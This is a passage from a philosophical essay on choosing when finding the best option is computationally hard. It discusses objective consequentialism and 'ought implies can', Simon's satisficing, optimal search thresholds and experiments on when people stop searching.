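Howard-Snyder nevertheless rejects a similar view, objective consequentialism, the moral theory that a person ought always to do what will in fact have the best consequences. Unlike the director's standard, it depends on how things will turn out and not on the agent's own probabilities and utilities. But both require an agent to do the best thing whether or not she can tell what it is.

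Suppose something important depends on a novice's beating Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion, and she tries and loses. She could have made any legal move at each turn. Given how Karpov would have replied, at least one series of moves would have beaten him. It still seems false that she could have beaten him, and so false that she ought to have. Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

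1. According to objective consequentialism, people ought to produce the best consequences in every situation.
2. In some situations, they cannot produce the best consequences.
3. A person ought to do something only if she can do it.
4. So in some situations it is not true that people ought to produce the best consequences, and objective consequentialism is false.

The second step depends on what "can" means. Howard-Snyder suggests that a person can do something only if choosing to do it would make her very likely to do it. Pete Sampras can ace most tennis players, even though he sometimes misses. Choosing to beat Karpov would not make the novice likely to win.

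Howard-Snyder also cites Mark Brown's logic of ability, in which a person may be able to do A-or-B without being able to do either. Someone who draws from a shuffled pack can draw a card that is red or black, but she cannot choose which colour she draws. Doing something also does not prove that one could do it. J. L. Austin disagreed, and thought that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt must have been able to sink it. If readers side with Austin and say that a novice who wins by a fluke could win, Howard-Snyder would accept that objective consequentialism has about one chance in a billion of being true, since guessing the best actions over a lifetime is about as unlikely as a novice beating Karpov.

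The same argument applies to the director. She can fund any affordable combination, and one of them is the best. But with only an afternoon and no computer, she is unlikely to fund the best one even if she tries. On Howard-Snyder's account of ability, she therefore cannot fund the best combination, so it is not true that she ought to.

If her costs are in round thousands and somebody lends her a laptop, she can find the best combination. If "ought" implies "can" in this sense, what she ought to do would change with the equipment in her office. This is not so odd, since a person who learns to swim may acquire a duty to rescue people from drowning. But the laptop makes no difference to which combination is best, so the best option would not always be the one she ought to choose.

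Wiland (2005), in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism*, argues that whatever a person does, she could almost certainly have done something else with better consequences, so if objective consequentialism is true, hardly any of her actions are right. Philosophy Now's *The Impossibility of Maximizing Good Consequences* adds that the chance of being right every time shrinks quickly over a series of choices. Even someone who found the best option nine times in ten would have about a half per cent chance of finding it fifty times in a row.

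A defender can answer that wrongness comes in degrees and that narrowly missing the best option hardly matters. This seems right. But then we learn how good a choice is from how far it falls short of the best, and calling it wrong adds very little, because nearly every choice is wrong on this view.

### Replies to the chess argument

Erik Carlson replied with the case of a locked safe, which Andrić discusses at length. The code is 448-961-5237, and a person who does not know it can still dial those ten digits, which would open the safe. Carlson thinks we can therefore say that she is able to open it. He proposes that ability requires only that she would succeed if she tried to perform the act under some description, such as "dialling 448-961-5237".

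Andrić answers that this gives people too many abilities. He borrows Wiland's example of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. Anyone who can type could press the right keys in the right order. If that made them able to write the article, ordinary morality would require them to write it, and it plainly does not.

Carlson's other reply is more promising. He points out that objective consequentialists can require the agent to dial 448-961-5237, which she can do, without requiring her to perform an act of the type "producing the best consequences". Dialling the number merely has the property of producing them. According to Andrić, Howard-Snyder answered in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999) that the theory would then be only a huge list of unrelated duties, such as making a certain chess move, checking one's email or taking two steps to the left.

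Andrić thinks every act on the list is there because its consequences are better than those of any alternative. This general formula explains why the acts are obligatory, but it is not a further instruction for the agent to follow. One could object that she ought to do what she ought to do, and that she cannot do *that* without knowing the code. Andrić accepts that if she ought to dial a number, then she ought to dial it, but he denies that she ought to dial it under the description "the act I ought to perform".

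This reply seems to work, and it also helps the director's defender. The director may not be able to "fund the best combination" at will, but she could "fund projects 2, 5, 11 and so on" at once if someone read her the list. The defender can say that she ought to fund those projects. This position is consistent, but it is uncomfortable because she has no way to tell that this list is the one she ought to follow.

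Andrić does not think that consistency is enough. He distinguishes not knowing *how* to do what is required from not knowing *which* act is required, and he believes the second kind of ignorance is ultimately fatal to objective consequentialism. In a book chapter, he argues that the considerations behind "ought implies can" count against the theory even where the theory does not violate the principle. Mozaffar Qizilbash took a similar position in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* (1999). He thought Howard-Snyder too quick to dismiss a version of the theory limited to actions people can perform, but he rejected that version too.

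Howard-Snyder also considers an objection, which she credits to Andrew Cortens, that the chess argument proves too much. People sometimes do not know which moral theory is correct, and so do not know how to do what they ought. By her reasoning, they would then be unable to do what they ought, so it would not be true that they ought to do what they ought, which is absurd. She replies that such cases are rare, because an earnest attempt to do the right thing almost always raises the probability of doing it.

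Raising the probability of success is a much weaker test of ability than making success very likely. The participants in Murawski and Bossaerts's experiment found the best knapsack far more often than random search would have, but they still failed in most of their attempts, so they passed only the weaker test. Whether the chess argument applies to someone like the director therefore depends on how likely success must be before a person counts as able.

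### Objective and subjective "ought"

Many philosophers would say that both sides are right, because "ought" has two senses. In Howard-Snyder's *It's the Thought that Counts* (2005), a driver called Agnes finds that her brakes have failed. She can go straight on into a busy intersection or swerve into a field that looks empty. She does not know that going straight on will hurt nobody and that swerving will kill someone. Agnes ought to go straight on in the objective sense, which depends on the facts, but she ought to swerve in the subjective sense, which depends on her evidence. Howard-Snyder considers the view that "ought" is ambiguous in this way and finds subjectivism about right and wrong more plausible than objectivism.

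Decision theory uses the subjective sense of "ought", because it relies on the agent's own probabilities. If the dinner guest brings white wine and her hosts serve beef, she was unlucky but still chose rationally. One might hope that this sense would help the director in the same way.

Unlike Agnes, who is missing a fact about the field, the director is not missing any fact about her projects. PhilPapers' *Objective and subjective consequentialism* describes the subjective theory as one on which the permissibility of an act depends on the agent's evidence about possible outcomes. The director's evidence settles which combination is best, so "ought" picks out the same combination whether it depends on the facts or on her evidence, and she cannot find that combination.

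An "ought" that the agent could act on would have to depend on what she has worked out as well as on what her evidence implies. Elinor Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness* (2013, summarised on PhilArchive) defends the view that rightness depends on what is prospectively best, given the agent's position. Mason notes that versions of this view differ in how much they allow for the agent's limitations.

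It is hard to say where the adjustment should stop. If an agent ought to do whatever seems best to her at the moment, a director who adds up carelessly chooses as well as one who adds up carefully. If the standard is what she would have concluded after reasonable thought, someone has to decide whether that means an hour or a month. Defenders of the strict view avoid this problem because they count everything that follows from the agent's evidence, however long it would take to work out, and this is perhaps the best argument for their view. Still, the difficulty of setting a limit does not show that the limit is wrong, and it is hard to believe that the director's duties extend to a trillion comparisons merely because any smaller number would be arbitrary.

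### What counts as an option

So far we have taken the option set for granted, and the standard model gives little help in finding it. Mullen notes that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories mostly do not specify which functions or propositions an agent can choose. This is a problem for an agent like Schwarz's, who thinks her options are A and B when they are really A and C.

The way an option is described can change the advice. In another of Schwarz's examples, a person finds a bush whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they are tutsan berries, and she values eating a blueberry at 5, being poisoned at −100 and walking away at 0. The expected utility of eating a berry is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−100) = −26.5. But the expected utility of eating *a blueberry* is 5, because that description excludes the poisonous berries. If the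 berries are blueberries, she can eat one, but it would still be a mistake to list eating a blueberry as an option and advise her to take it.

Schwarz proposes several conditions on a good list of options. The agent must be able to make each option true by some decision (he calls this Ability). For everything the agent can bring about, the list must include an option that would bring it about if chosen (Cover). No option may be just a vaguer version of another, as raising a hand is a vaguer version of raising the left hand (Maximality). He also considers Deliberational Certainty, which requires that the agent could rationally become certain of an option merely by deciding on it.

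Schwarz illustrates this last condition with a choice between two berries, where the agent knows that one is a blueberry but not which. She can be sure that some decision would lead to her eating the blueberry, but she cannot become certain that she will eat it just by making up her mind. For the director, "fund the best combination" fails the condition in the same way, while "fund projects 2, 5, 11 and so on" comes much closer to meeting it. For an ideal agent, who knows which combination is best, both descriptions would meet it equally well.

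The conditions are hard to satisfy together. Jeffrey described a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle by choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each position. But the marksman could not describe these positions, let alone become certain which one he had chosen. Describing the options as decisions or intentions does not help much, since "I decide to shoot at the target" fits thousands of different choices.

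Schwarz proposes giving each internal state that controls the agent's behaviour its own label. He compares the agent to a robot that chooses among motor commands. The robot learns that one command usually moves it to the left, perhaps with probability 0.8, and that the command is less reliable when the floor is slippery. The label does not describe any movement, so when the robot chooses, it becomes certain of the label but remains uncertain about what will happen. The agent who confuses B with C then has a label that she expects to lead to B but that actually leads to C. She can rationally choose this label, and her list need not include a false option.

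Schwarz acknowledges that the proposal has limits. If a demon would strike the agent down as soon as she began to decide to turn left, she cannot choose that label. He is inclined to restrict decision theory to cases in which agents have full control over their decisions. Mullen argues instead that options are typically decisions the agent is certain she can make, and that she ought to do as much as she can of the best one.

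Neither account shortens the director's search, because she may have a perfect list of options and still not know which is best. Schwarz holds that a computation inside the agent, using only the agent's beliefs, should in principle be able to carry out the rules of decision theory. Such a computation could in principle compare all her combinations, but her time is limited because she has to vote on Friday.

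### Choices that may fail

Pollock attacks another assumption of the standard model, that agents can infallibly perform whatever action they choose. He calls this action omnipotence. Suppose someone would enjoy going to the cinema more than staying at home with a book, but can get there only by bus, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. The expected value of *going* to the cinema does not reflect the risk of a strike, because it covers only cases in which the person goes.

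An obvious repair is to evaluate trying to go instead. But Pollock points out that people cannot always try. If you watch someone throw a wooden block into an incinerator and he then asks you to paint it red, there is nothing you could do that would count as trying. He therefore proposes a more complicated measure:

expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)]

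Here EV is the ordinary expected value, and doing nothing means trying none of the alternatives. In one of Pollock's examples, an agent gets $10 whatever she does. Action A would bring her another $10, but she has only a 50 per cent chance of being able to try it. Action B would bring her another $1, and she is sure she can do it. If we multiplied each total payoff by the chance of being able to try the action, A would be worth $10 and B $11, so B would wrongly rank higher. Pollock's measure gives 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 for A and 1 × (11 − 10) = 1 for B. He shows that ranking actions this way amounts to ranking policies of the form "try A if you can try A".

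Pollock remarks that a person may be unable to try to paint a certain block because it is in a pile of blocks and she does not know which one it is. The director is in much the same position with the best combination. She can *look for* it, but until she finds it she has no plan for funding it.

Pollock's measure corrects the value of each action for the chance of failure. The agent must still find the action with the highest corrected value, which is no easier than before when there are a trillion actions. Pollock says other serious problems remain for the repaired theory.

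### What the view has to concede

Some choices are sensible even though the agent *knows* that they are not the best. Take the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π again, and suppose an agent can bet that it is 0, bet that it is 1, or decline to bet and receive £90. She wins £100 if she bets correctly and loses £100 if she doesn't. The definition of π determines which bet wins, so she knows that one of them is certain to pay £100 and that declining is not her best option. But if she has no idea what the digit is, she should surely still decline.

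Frank Jackson gave a well-known case of this kind in 1991. A doctor can prescribe a drug that will partly relieve a patient's condition, or choose between two others, one that will cure him and one that will kill him. She cannot tell which is which. Standard decision theory handles this case well, because her evidence does not settle which drug is the cure and the first drug has the highest expected utility. In the case of π, the evidence does settle the digit, so an agent with coherent probabilities would know it and place the winning bet.

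It seems wrong to say that the agent who declines made an excusable mistake. Excuses are for people who would have chosen differently if they had seen what was wrong with their choice. She saw before she chose that declining was not the best option, and anyone in her position who bet instead would be reckless. The defender therefore has to admit that there is a sense in which she chose as she ought, and the standard model has no such sense. One way to add it is to judge her act and her deliberation separately, and another is to let her assign probabilities to what she has not worked out.

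The view does give some guidance. When the director has added up two combinations, she should prefer the one with the higher total, and if she sees a swap that would improve her selection at no cost, she should make it. But suppose she has spent the afternoon on her list, and the best combination she has found is worth 412 points. "Fund the best one" does not help her decide whether to put that combination to the vote or keep looking.

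## The view that a good enough option is the right aim

If the director had decided in the morning that any combination worth at least 400 points would do, she could put her 412-point combination to the vote and stop searching. Herbert Simon called this method satisficing. He thought that people often decide this way, and that it can be the rational way to decide. Someone who satisfices sets an aspiration level, the standard an option must meet, and takes the first option she finds that meets it.

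### Why Simon gave up on the best option

Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, traces the idea to a mid-1930s study of Milwaukee playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on their aims, yet they argued constantly about how to divide spending between upkeep and staff to supervise play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one use to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. They couldn't, because nobody could measure that good. Even their rough ideas about it conflicted, since the public works administrator thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place for children to play with adult help.

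Simon's 1955 paper proposed to replace the rationality of "economic man" with a kind that is possible with the information and computing power people actually have. In his 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he named the two kinds. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The prices and the nutrients determine the answer, however anyone arrives at it. Someone who finds the cheapest diet by luck is substantively rational but not procedurally rational, and the reverse is true of someone who searches sensibly but ends up paying a few pence too much.

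Simon saw no point in prescribing a best solution if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of effort. For problems like the travelling salesman problem, he wanted a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions.

Simon overstated how far out of reach the best option is. He wrote that finding the shortest tour was infeasible for problems of any size and complexity, and would remain so for future computers. The proof of a shortest tour through 81,998 Korean bars shows otherwise. But his argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a salesman who leaves tomorrow can't wait three months for a proof. Simon also described the gap between the world's complexity and human computing power as an empirical fact, not a logical necessity.

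An agent who settles for less than the best can either keep a realistic description of her problem and accept a good enough solution, or simplify the problem until she can solve it exactly. Simon and three colleagues simplified the problem when they designed a rule for setting a factory's production levels. They assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula, which made the best plan easy to compute. They did not think real costs were quadratic, but they expected the best plan for the simplified factory to be a good plan for the real one. Similarly, if the director's costs were given to the penny, she could round each one up to the next thousand pounds and use a laptop to find the best combination for the rounded costs. That combination would be affordable and probably close to the best, but she couldn't be certain it was the best for her real costs.

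### How a satisficer searches

Satisficing in its simplest form takes four steps.

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine an option.
3. If it meets the level, take it and stop.
4. If it does not, examine another. If option after option fails, lower the level.

To follow these steps, the agent must be able to tell whether the option she is considering is good enough. She does not need to know how many options there are, what the rest are like, or how much time, effort or money the search will take.

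In Simon's chess example, a player who finds a sequence of moves that forces checkmate generally plays it without asking whether another move would also force mate. Simon tried this approach on two middle-game positions. Such a position allows about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, but he could choose a move after looking at fewer than 100 of them.

The chess player can also be certain that he has a best option. If all wins are equally good, no other move can improve on one that forces mate. The same holds whenever the agent cares only about whether an option passes some test. A person who needs to open a door has no reason to try more keys once one has turned. In these cases a satisficer and an optimiser should do the same thing, and being certain takes very little effort. The director's case is different because 413 points would be better than 412.

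A satisficer also does not need a single scale for comparing options. Someone choosing a job may care about salary, climate and pleasant work without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth. She can set a separate standard for each and take the first job that meets all three. The Milwaukee administrators could have agreed on a minimum standard of upkeep and a minimum number of supervised hours, and looked for a budget that provided both.

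A searcher's standards may be too high for any option to meet. Simon argued that aspiration levels change with experience. They rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find, so a searcher eventually expects roughly what her surroundings can supply. She can also look for options she had not considered. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were very reluctant to keep to the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

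Finding an option that meets a high standard can be as hard as finding the best one. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, a brain-imaging study of twenty volunteers, used the satisficer's version of the knapsack problem. The volunteers saw a set of items, a weight limit and a target value, and had to say whether any selection within the limit reached the target. This question is NP-complete, and it is what makes the director's problem hard. If her target is 400 and many combinations exceed it, she will soon find one. If her target is 419 and the best combination is worth 418, she can't know that she should give up without proving that every combination falls short. Satisficing therefore saves effort only when the target is well below the maximum, or when she is willing to lower it.

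A ceiling of the kind used in branch and bound gives her a reasonable way to choose a level. If she can prove that no combination is worth more than 420 points, she might accept anything within 2 per cent of that. Her 412 points would pass, because 98 per cent of 420 is 411.6. She would know that she had given up at most eight points, though not which combination is best.

### When a threshold is the best policy

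Taking the first option above a certain level is sometimes the best way to search. Suppose a buyer can choose among 1,000 second-hand pianos. Their values to her are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and she learns the value of each only by visiting it. Each visit uses up time and fares worth 2 points to her. She can go back for any piano she has already seen.

If the best piano so far is worth r, another visit helps only if it turns up something better. The chance of that is (100 − r)/100, and the average improvement when it happens is (100 − r)/2. The expected gain from one more visit is the product of the two, and she should keep looking as long as it exceeds the cost. The two are equal when

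(100 − r)²/200 = 2,

which gives r = 80. Economists call this figure the reservation value. With 75 in hand, another visit would gain her 3.125 points on average for a cost of 2, so she should go. With 85, it would gain 1.125, so she should stop.

One piano in five is worth more than 80, so on average she makes five visits, which lose her 10 points. The piano she takes is worth 90 on average, so she nets 80.

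| Level at which she stops | Average number of visits | Average value of the piano | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −100.5 |

Although she can be certain that 80 is the right level, this rule will almost never get her the best piano. About 200 of the 1,000 are worth more than 80, and she buys the first of these she finds, so her chance of getting the best is about one in 200. To be certain of getting it, she would have to visit all 1,000, unless she happened to find one worth exactly 100. Visiting them all would use up 2,000 points, for a piano worth about 10 more than the one she would otherwise have bought.

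The table also shows that she loses little if the level is moderately wrong, since any level from 60 to 90 leaves her with at least 75. Setting it much too high is far worse than setting it too low by the same amount, because the number of visits grows quickly as the level approaches the maximum.

Economists worked out rules of this kind from the 1950s onwards. The appendix to Simon's 1955 paper has one for a person selling a house who must accept or refuse each day's offers before seeing the next day's. Her lowest acceptable price on any day should equal the price she can expect on average if she refuses and sets her later prices in the best way. She can calculate these prices by working back from the last day. Suppose she receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £300,000, and must sell by the fifth day. On that day she will take whatever she is offered, on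 average £250,000. So on the fourth day she should refuse anything below £250,000. Her lowest acceptable price is £262,500 on the third day, about £269,500 on the second and about £274,200 on the first.

George Stigler's 1961 work on how many sellers a buyer should approach made the cost of search a standard topic in economics. John McCall applied the idea to job offers in 1970. In 1979 Martin Weitzman covered options that differ in what the searcher expects of them and in what they cost to inspect. Each option has its own reservation value, and the searcher should inspect them from the highest to the lowest, stopping when she has found something worth more than the reservation value of every remaining option. This rule can put a risky option ahead of a safe one. Suppose two boxes cost 2 each to inspect. One certainly contains 70, and the other has a one in five chance of containing 100 and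 is otherwise empty. The certain box has a reservation value of 68. The risky box's reservation value solves 0.2 × (100 − r) = 2, so it is 90. She should open the risky box first, even though its contents are worth only 20 on average, because she can still open the other if it is empty.

Simon distinguished satisficing from optimising with the cost of search included. The piano buyer could calculate her level only because she knew how the values were distributed and what each visit would cost. Simon pointed out that the house seller needs almost complete information about future offers to set the best prices, and he thought that people generally don't know what it will cost to find further options. He expected a real seller to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, add that finding an optimal stopping point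 requires a new kind of omniscience, because the searcher must foresee what further search would turn up, what it would cost and what she would miss in the meantime.

The cruder method can do well. Suppose the piano buyer knows neither the distribution nor the cost. She starts with a target of 100 points, lowers it by one point after every visit, and buys the best piano she has seen as soon as it meets the target. On average, she will make about nine visits and finish with a net of about 75 points, only 5 fewer than a buyer who knows both.

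But she does well partly by luck. If the pianos in her town were worth between 0 and 10, she would make about 91 visits under the same rule, and lose 182 points to searching, before her standards fell far enough for her to accept one. Todd and Gigerenzer hold that a simple rule is rational or irrational only relative to a particular environment, and they use evolution and learning to explain how people come to have rules that suit their own. This seems right, but it means an agent in an unfamiliar environment has no guarantee that her way of adjusting her standards is sensible.

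Simon thought that in the long run a person whose aspirations adjust to experience might even choose as well as one who calculated the optimal stopping point. The two would still differ in what they had to know. One needs a forecast of how the search will go, and the other needs only a memory of how past searches went. (Whether an agent should try to estimate the value of further thought is a question for those who put the cost of thinking into the calculation.)

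### Taking less when better is available

Critics say that satisficing is irrational because it tells people to take less when they could have more. Simon raised this objection himself. A house seller may regard $15,000 as acceptable and both $16,000 and $25,000 as very satisfactory, but surely she would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that in many cases she never chooses between the two offers, because she must accept or refuse $16,000 before she knows whether anyone will offer more. In other cases, he said, the extra money might add so little to her satisfaction that treating the two prices as equal is a fair approximation.

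If both offers arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes the higher one, since his appendix has her accept the highest of several offers that exceed her price. That price determines when she stops looking, but she still prefers the better of the options she has found. Likewise, if a colleague shows the foundation director that one swap would raise her total from 412 to 415 at no extra cost, she should make the swap, even though 412 was good enough to end her search.

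The objection gets much of its force from an ambiguity in "she knows there is a better option". The director may be nearly sure that *some* combination is worth more than 412 without knowing of any particular combination that is. If she knew of one, she could fund it. When she stops searching, she gives up another evening of looking, which may not lead to a better combination and may not be worthwhile even if she is certain that better ones exist. The piano buyer who stops at 85 is in this position. She can be practically certain that more than a hundred better pianos are for sale, but finding one would cost her more than it would gain her on average.

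In work from 1984 onwards, the philosopher Michael Slote defended the much stronger view that a person can rationally turn down an option she knows to be better, even when taking it would require no sacrifice. He mentions fairy tales in which someone granted a single wish asks only for enough money to keep his family comfortable for the rest of their lives. The hero could have asked for far more, but readers don't usually think him irrational. Slote thinks he shows reasonable moderation, like someone who declines a second snack she would have enjoyed.

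These examples don't clearly support Slote. The hero may think that great wealth would spoil his family, and the person who refuses the snack may dislike feeling full or enjoy being easily contented. In that case, the option they turn down is not better by their own standards. To test Slote's claim, we have to suppose that the hero thinks the larger sum would be better, all things considered, for him and everyone he cares about, and that he still asks for the smaller one. He then seems to have no reason for his choice. "It was enough" would explain why he was content with the smaller sum, but not why he preferred it to the larger. Philip Pettit made a similar criticism in a 1984 reply to Slote.

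David Schmidtz's position in the 1990s was closer to Simon's. He thought that people satisfice within one part of their lives to do better overall. A couple looking for a house have other things to do with their weekends, so they stop when they find one that is good enough. If they were offered two houses at the same price and thought one was better, their policy of stopping early would give them no reason to buy the worse one. Michael Byron argued that satisficing is rational only as a means to doing as well as one can. He later edited the collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004), which includes essays by Slote and Schmidtz. Another contributor, James Dreier, argues that satisficing makes sense in ethics but not in rational choice. Morality might require a person to do enough for others and leave the rest up to her, but it is harder to see what would entitle her to ignore a benefit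 that she herself cares about.

Schmidtz's view seems more defensible. An aspiration level can justify not looking for a better option, but not refusing one that the agent has already found and could take without further sacrifice. The foundation director only needs to justify not looking.

### Picking among options that seem the same

When the search is over, an agent may have several options that she can't tell apart. In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that a person *chooses* only when she takes an option because she prefers it, and *picks* when she is indifferent between several options but would rather have any of them than none. A shopper facing a row of identical soup tins has to pick.

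Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, takes an example from a Bob Dylan song. Frankie Lee needs money, and his friend Judas Priest puts down a roll of tens and tells him to take his pick. Suppose Frankie may take one note, gives each a probability of 0.999 of being genuine, and values a genuine note at 10 and a forged one at −5. Every note then has an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−5) = 9.985, so they all tie for best. Frankie can be certain that the note he takes is a best option by his own probabilities and utilities, even though he can't be certain that it is genuine.

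Exact ties are easy to break. If one of the notes is made of a new plastic that nobody can forge, Frankie should take that one. If the notes lie in a row and he has to reach a little further for each successive note, he should take the nearest.

For this reason Weatherson thinks true ties are rare. His second character, David, stops at a supermarket for chickpeas, milk and eggs. The cans of chickpeas look alike, but one has a slight dent and another a faded label that suggests it is older. Each difference may slightly raise the chance that the contents have gone bad. The cans almost certainly differ in expected utility, so expected utility theory permits David to take only the highest-ranked one. Yet it seems obvious that he may take any can within easy reach that isn't visibly damaged, and that he can know this. Weatherson concludes that the theory, as philosophers usually state it, is wrong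 about such choices.

David would do worse by carefully looking for the best can than by grabbing one without comparing, and he can know this before he starts. Suppose a small dent raises the chance of spoilage by one in a million, and a spoiled can would do him £5,000 worth of harm. Taking the dented can then loses him half a penny on average. A defender could reply that this is still a mistake, just one too small to mention, but avoiding it by comparing labels for two minutes would use more than half a penny's worth of his time.

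David does check some things, such as the date on the milk, which is printed in large type. He also opens the egg carton to look for cracks, but he doesn't turn it over, because the eggs fell out the one time he tried. In each case he weighs the trouble of a check against what it is likely to reveal. Weatherson calls this satisficing, by which he means any way of choosing that is sensitive to limits on time and other resources. He notes that some use the word only for taking the first option above a fixed level, and others for any method that doesn't optimise. By Weatherson's definition, the piano buyer satisfices when she calculates her level of 80. Simon would have said that she optimises, since he contrasted satisficing with calculating the marginal cost and return of search.

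### How people decide when to stop

Weatherson describes surveys, published in 2002, in which Barry Schwartz and colleagues divided consumers into maximisers, who insist on the best, and satisficers, who accept a good enough option. The maximisers were less happy with their purchases and their lives. In a later study of job seekers, the maximisers found better-paid jobs but were less satisfied with them. Weatherson is cautious about these results because the effect disappeared when people were divided into the two groups in a different way, and because even a firm correlation wouldn't show that any particular maximiser would be happier if she stopped maximising.

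Researchers can observe the search itself in laboratory experiments. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) studied how people choose when they don't examine every option. Each option was a sum of money, written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. The best option was the one with the highest total. Participants had all the information they needed on the screen, but they had to do the arithmetic to find that option.

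In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices, with no time limit, from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a sum with three or seven operations, and each student received the value of her choices in two rounds drawn at random. The students missed the best option in almost 38 per cent of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17 per cent of the most they could have earned. They missed it about 7 per cent of the time with ten short sums and 65 per cent of the time with forty long ones, where they lost $7.12 a round.

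To see how people searched, Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 students. A student could change her selection at any time during a two-minute round. The computer then chose a moment at random and paid her for the option she had selected at that moment. She therefore had good reason to keep her best find selected throughout, and her changes of selection left a record of the search. Students mostly moved from lower sums to higher ones, as they would if they worked out one option at a time and kept the best. For 68 of the 76, the record fitted this pattern better than at least 95 per cent of simulated records of random selections.

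The students also seemed to stop once they found an option that was good enough. In each version of the task, Caplin and colleagues could identify a fixed sum such that most students stopped early if they found an option worth more than that sum, and kept searching otherwise. If the students had instead looked at every option and made arithmetic mistakes, the mistakes would have had to be very large, and they would not explain why the students so rarely switched to an option worth less.

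Simon predicted a level of this kind, but the theory of optimal search predicts one too, as the piano buyer shows. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two further predictions from satisficing. A searcher who stops before looking at everything should choose the last option she looked at, and the value of the best option she has found so far should predict whether she keeps looking. Both predictions also hold for someone who has calculated her reservation value, so they don't distinguish satisficing from optimal search.

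Two details of the experiment come closer to doing so. In the second version, a later find was less likely to count, because the computer might already have chosen its moment. Someone who weighed costs against benefits would therefore have become less demanding as the round went on. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this and suggest the students used a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many situations. But they found some evidence that students set lower levels in this version than in the first, as they would if they were weighing costs.

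Students also set higher levels when the list was longer. The piano buyer's equation contains the cost of a visit and the spread of values but not the number of pianos, so her level would be 80 whether there were 100 pianos or 1,000. But a longer list is more likely to contain some very high sums, and Simon expected people to raise their aspirations where good options are plentiful. The result therefore fits his account better than it fits the simplest model of optimal search, although it counts against a standard that doesn't change with circumstances.

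In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose from displays of different sizes. People were good at choosing the best of the items they had looked at. According to the researchers, the rule they used to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

In Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack experiment, participants usually began with the items with the most value for their weight, then swapped items in and out to look for improvements. Fewer people found the best selection on problems where this greedy start led further from it, and the success rate on individual problems ranged from under 3 per cent to 74 per cent. Participants who spent more time on a problem tended to submit more valuable selections, but they were no more likely to submit the best one.

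Their stopping behaviour is harder to explain. Participants spent an average of 172 seconds on each attempt, most of it without improvement. The average gain from further search soon fell to zero, but they kept searching well past that point. Murawski and Bossaerts take this as evidence against both standard accounts. A person who weighs costs against benefits should stop when the benefits run out. A person with an aspiration level should stop as soon as she reaches it, so her last step should be an improvement. A person whose aspiration level was impossibly high would search until time ran out, which participants did in only 12 of 320 attempts.

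The argument is less damaging to Simon than it looks, because it assumes that the level stays fixed. If a participant's hopes fall as she fails to improve her selection, she will search for a while without success and then settle for what she has, often before time is up. Murawski and Bossaerts found this pattern. The argument also doesn't rule out that participants weighed the gain they expected from searching further against the time and effort it would take. The average gain was zero, but participants didn't know that, and they may have thought a further improvement likely enough to justify another minute.

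The instructions may also have prolonged the search. Participants earned more the closer they came to the best value, but the experimenters asked them to submit a selection when they believed they had found the solution. Some of the time that seemed wasted may have been spent checking, because a person who wants to be sure that her selection is the best has to keep looking after she has found it, with no sign on the screen of when she can stop.

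Later knapsack studies have not settled the matter. *Not so smart?*, a 2023 study, used the same eight problems to test so-called smart drugs and found that they increased people's effort but lowered its quality. Time spent is therefore an unreliable measure of how much useful searching someone has done. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, also from 2023, cites human experiments in which a problem's complexity affected how long people took, how hard they worked and how well they did. Both accounts are consistent with this, since a fixed standard takes longer to reach on a harder problem, and a person who weighs the effort of searching against its benefits may also search longer if she thinks there is more to gain.

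A cleaner test would charge people for each option they inspect and then change the charge without changing the options. If the piano buyer weighs the charge, raising it from 2 to 8 points a visit should lower her level from 80 to 60 at once. A satisficer would lower her level only after some disappointing searches.

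## The view that the cost of thinking belongs in the calculation

The foundation director could also weigh the likely gain from searching against the time it takes. Her best combination so far scores 412 points, and she would give up three points to have another evening free. She should keep looking if she expects an evening's work to add five points, but put her combination to the vote if she expects it to add two. On this view, an agent should keep thinking as long as it expects further thought to be worth more than the time it takes, and then take the option that looks best.

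The statistician I. J. Good gave the view its usual terms in 1971, when he distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I is maximising expected utility. Type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as quoted in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. According to Halpern and Pass's *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Good had already remarked in 1952 that the cost of computing can make a less good method preferable. If the director spent a year finding the best combination, her final choice would be type I rational, but spending a year on it would probably not be type II rational.

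### What one more computation is worth

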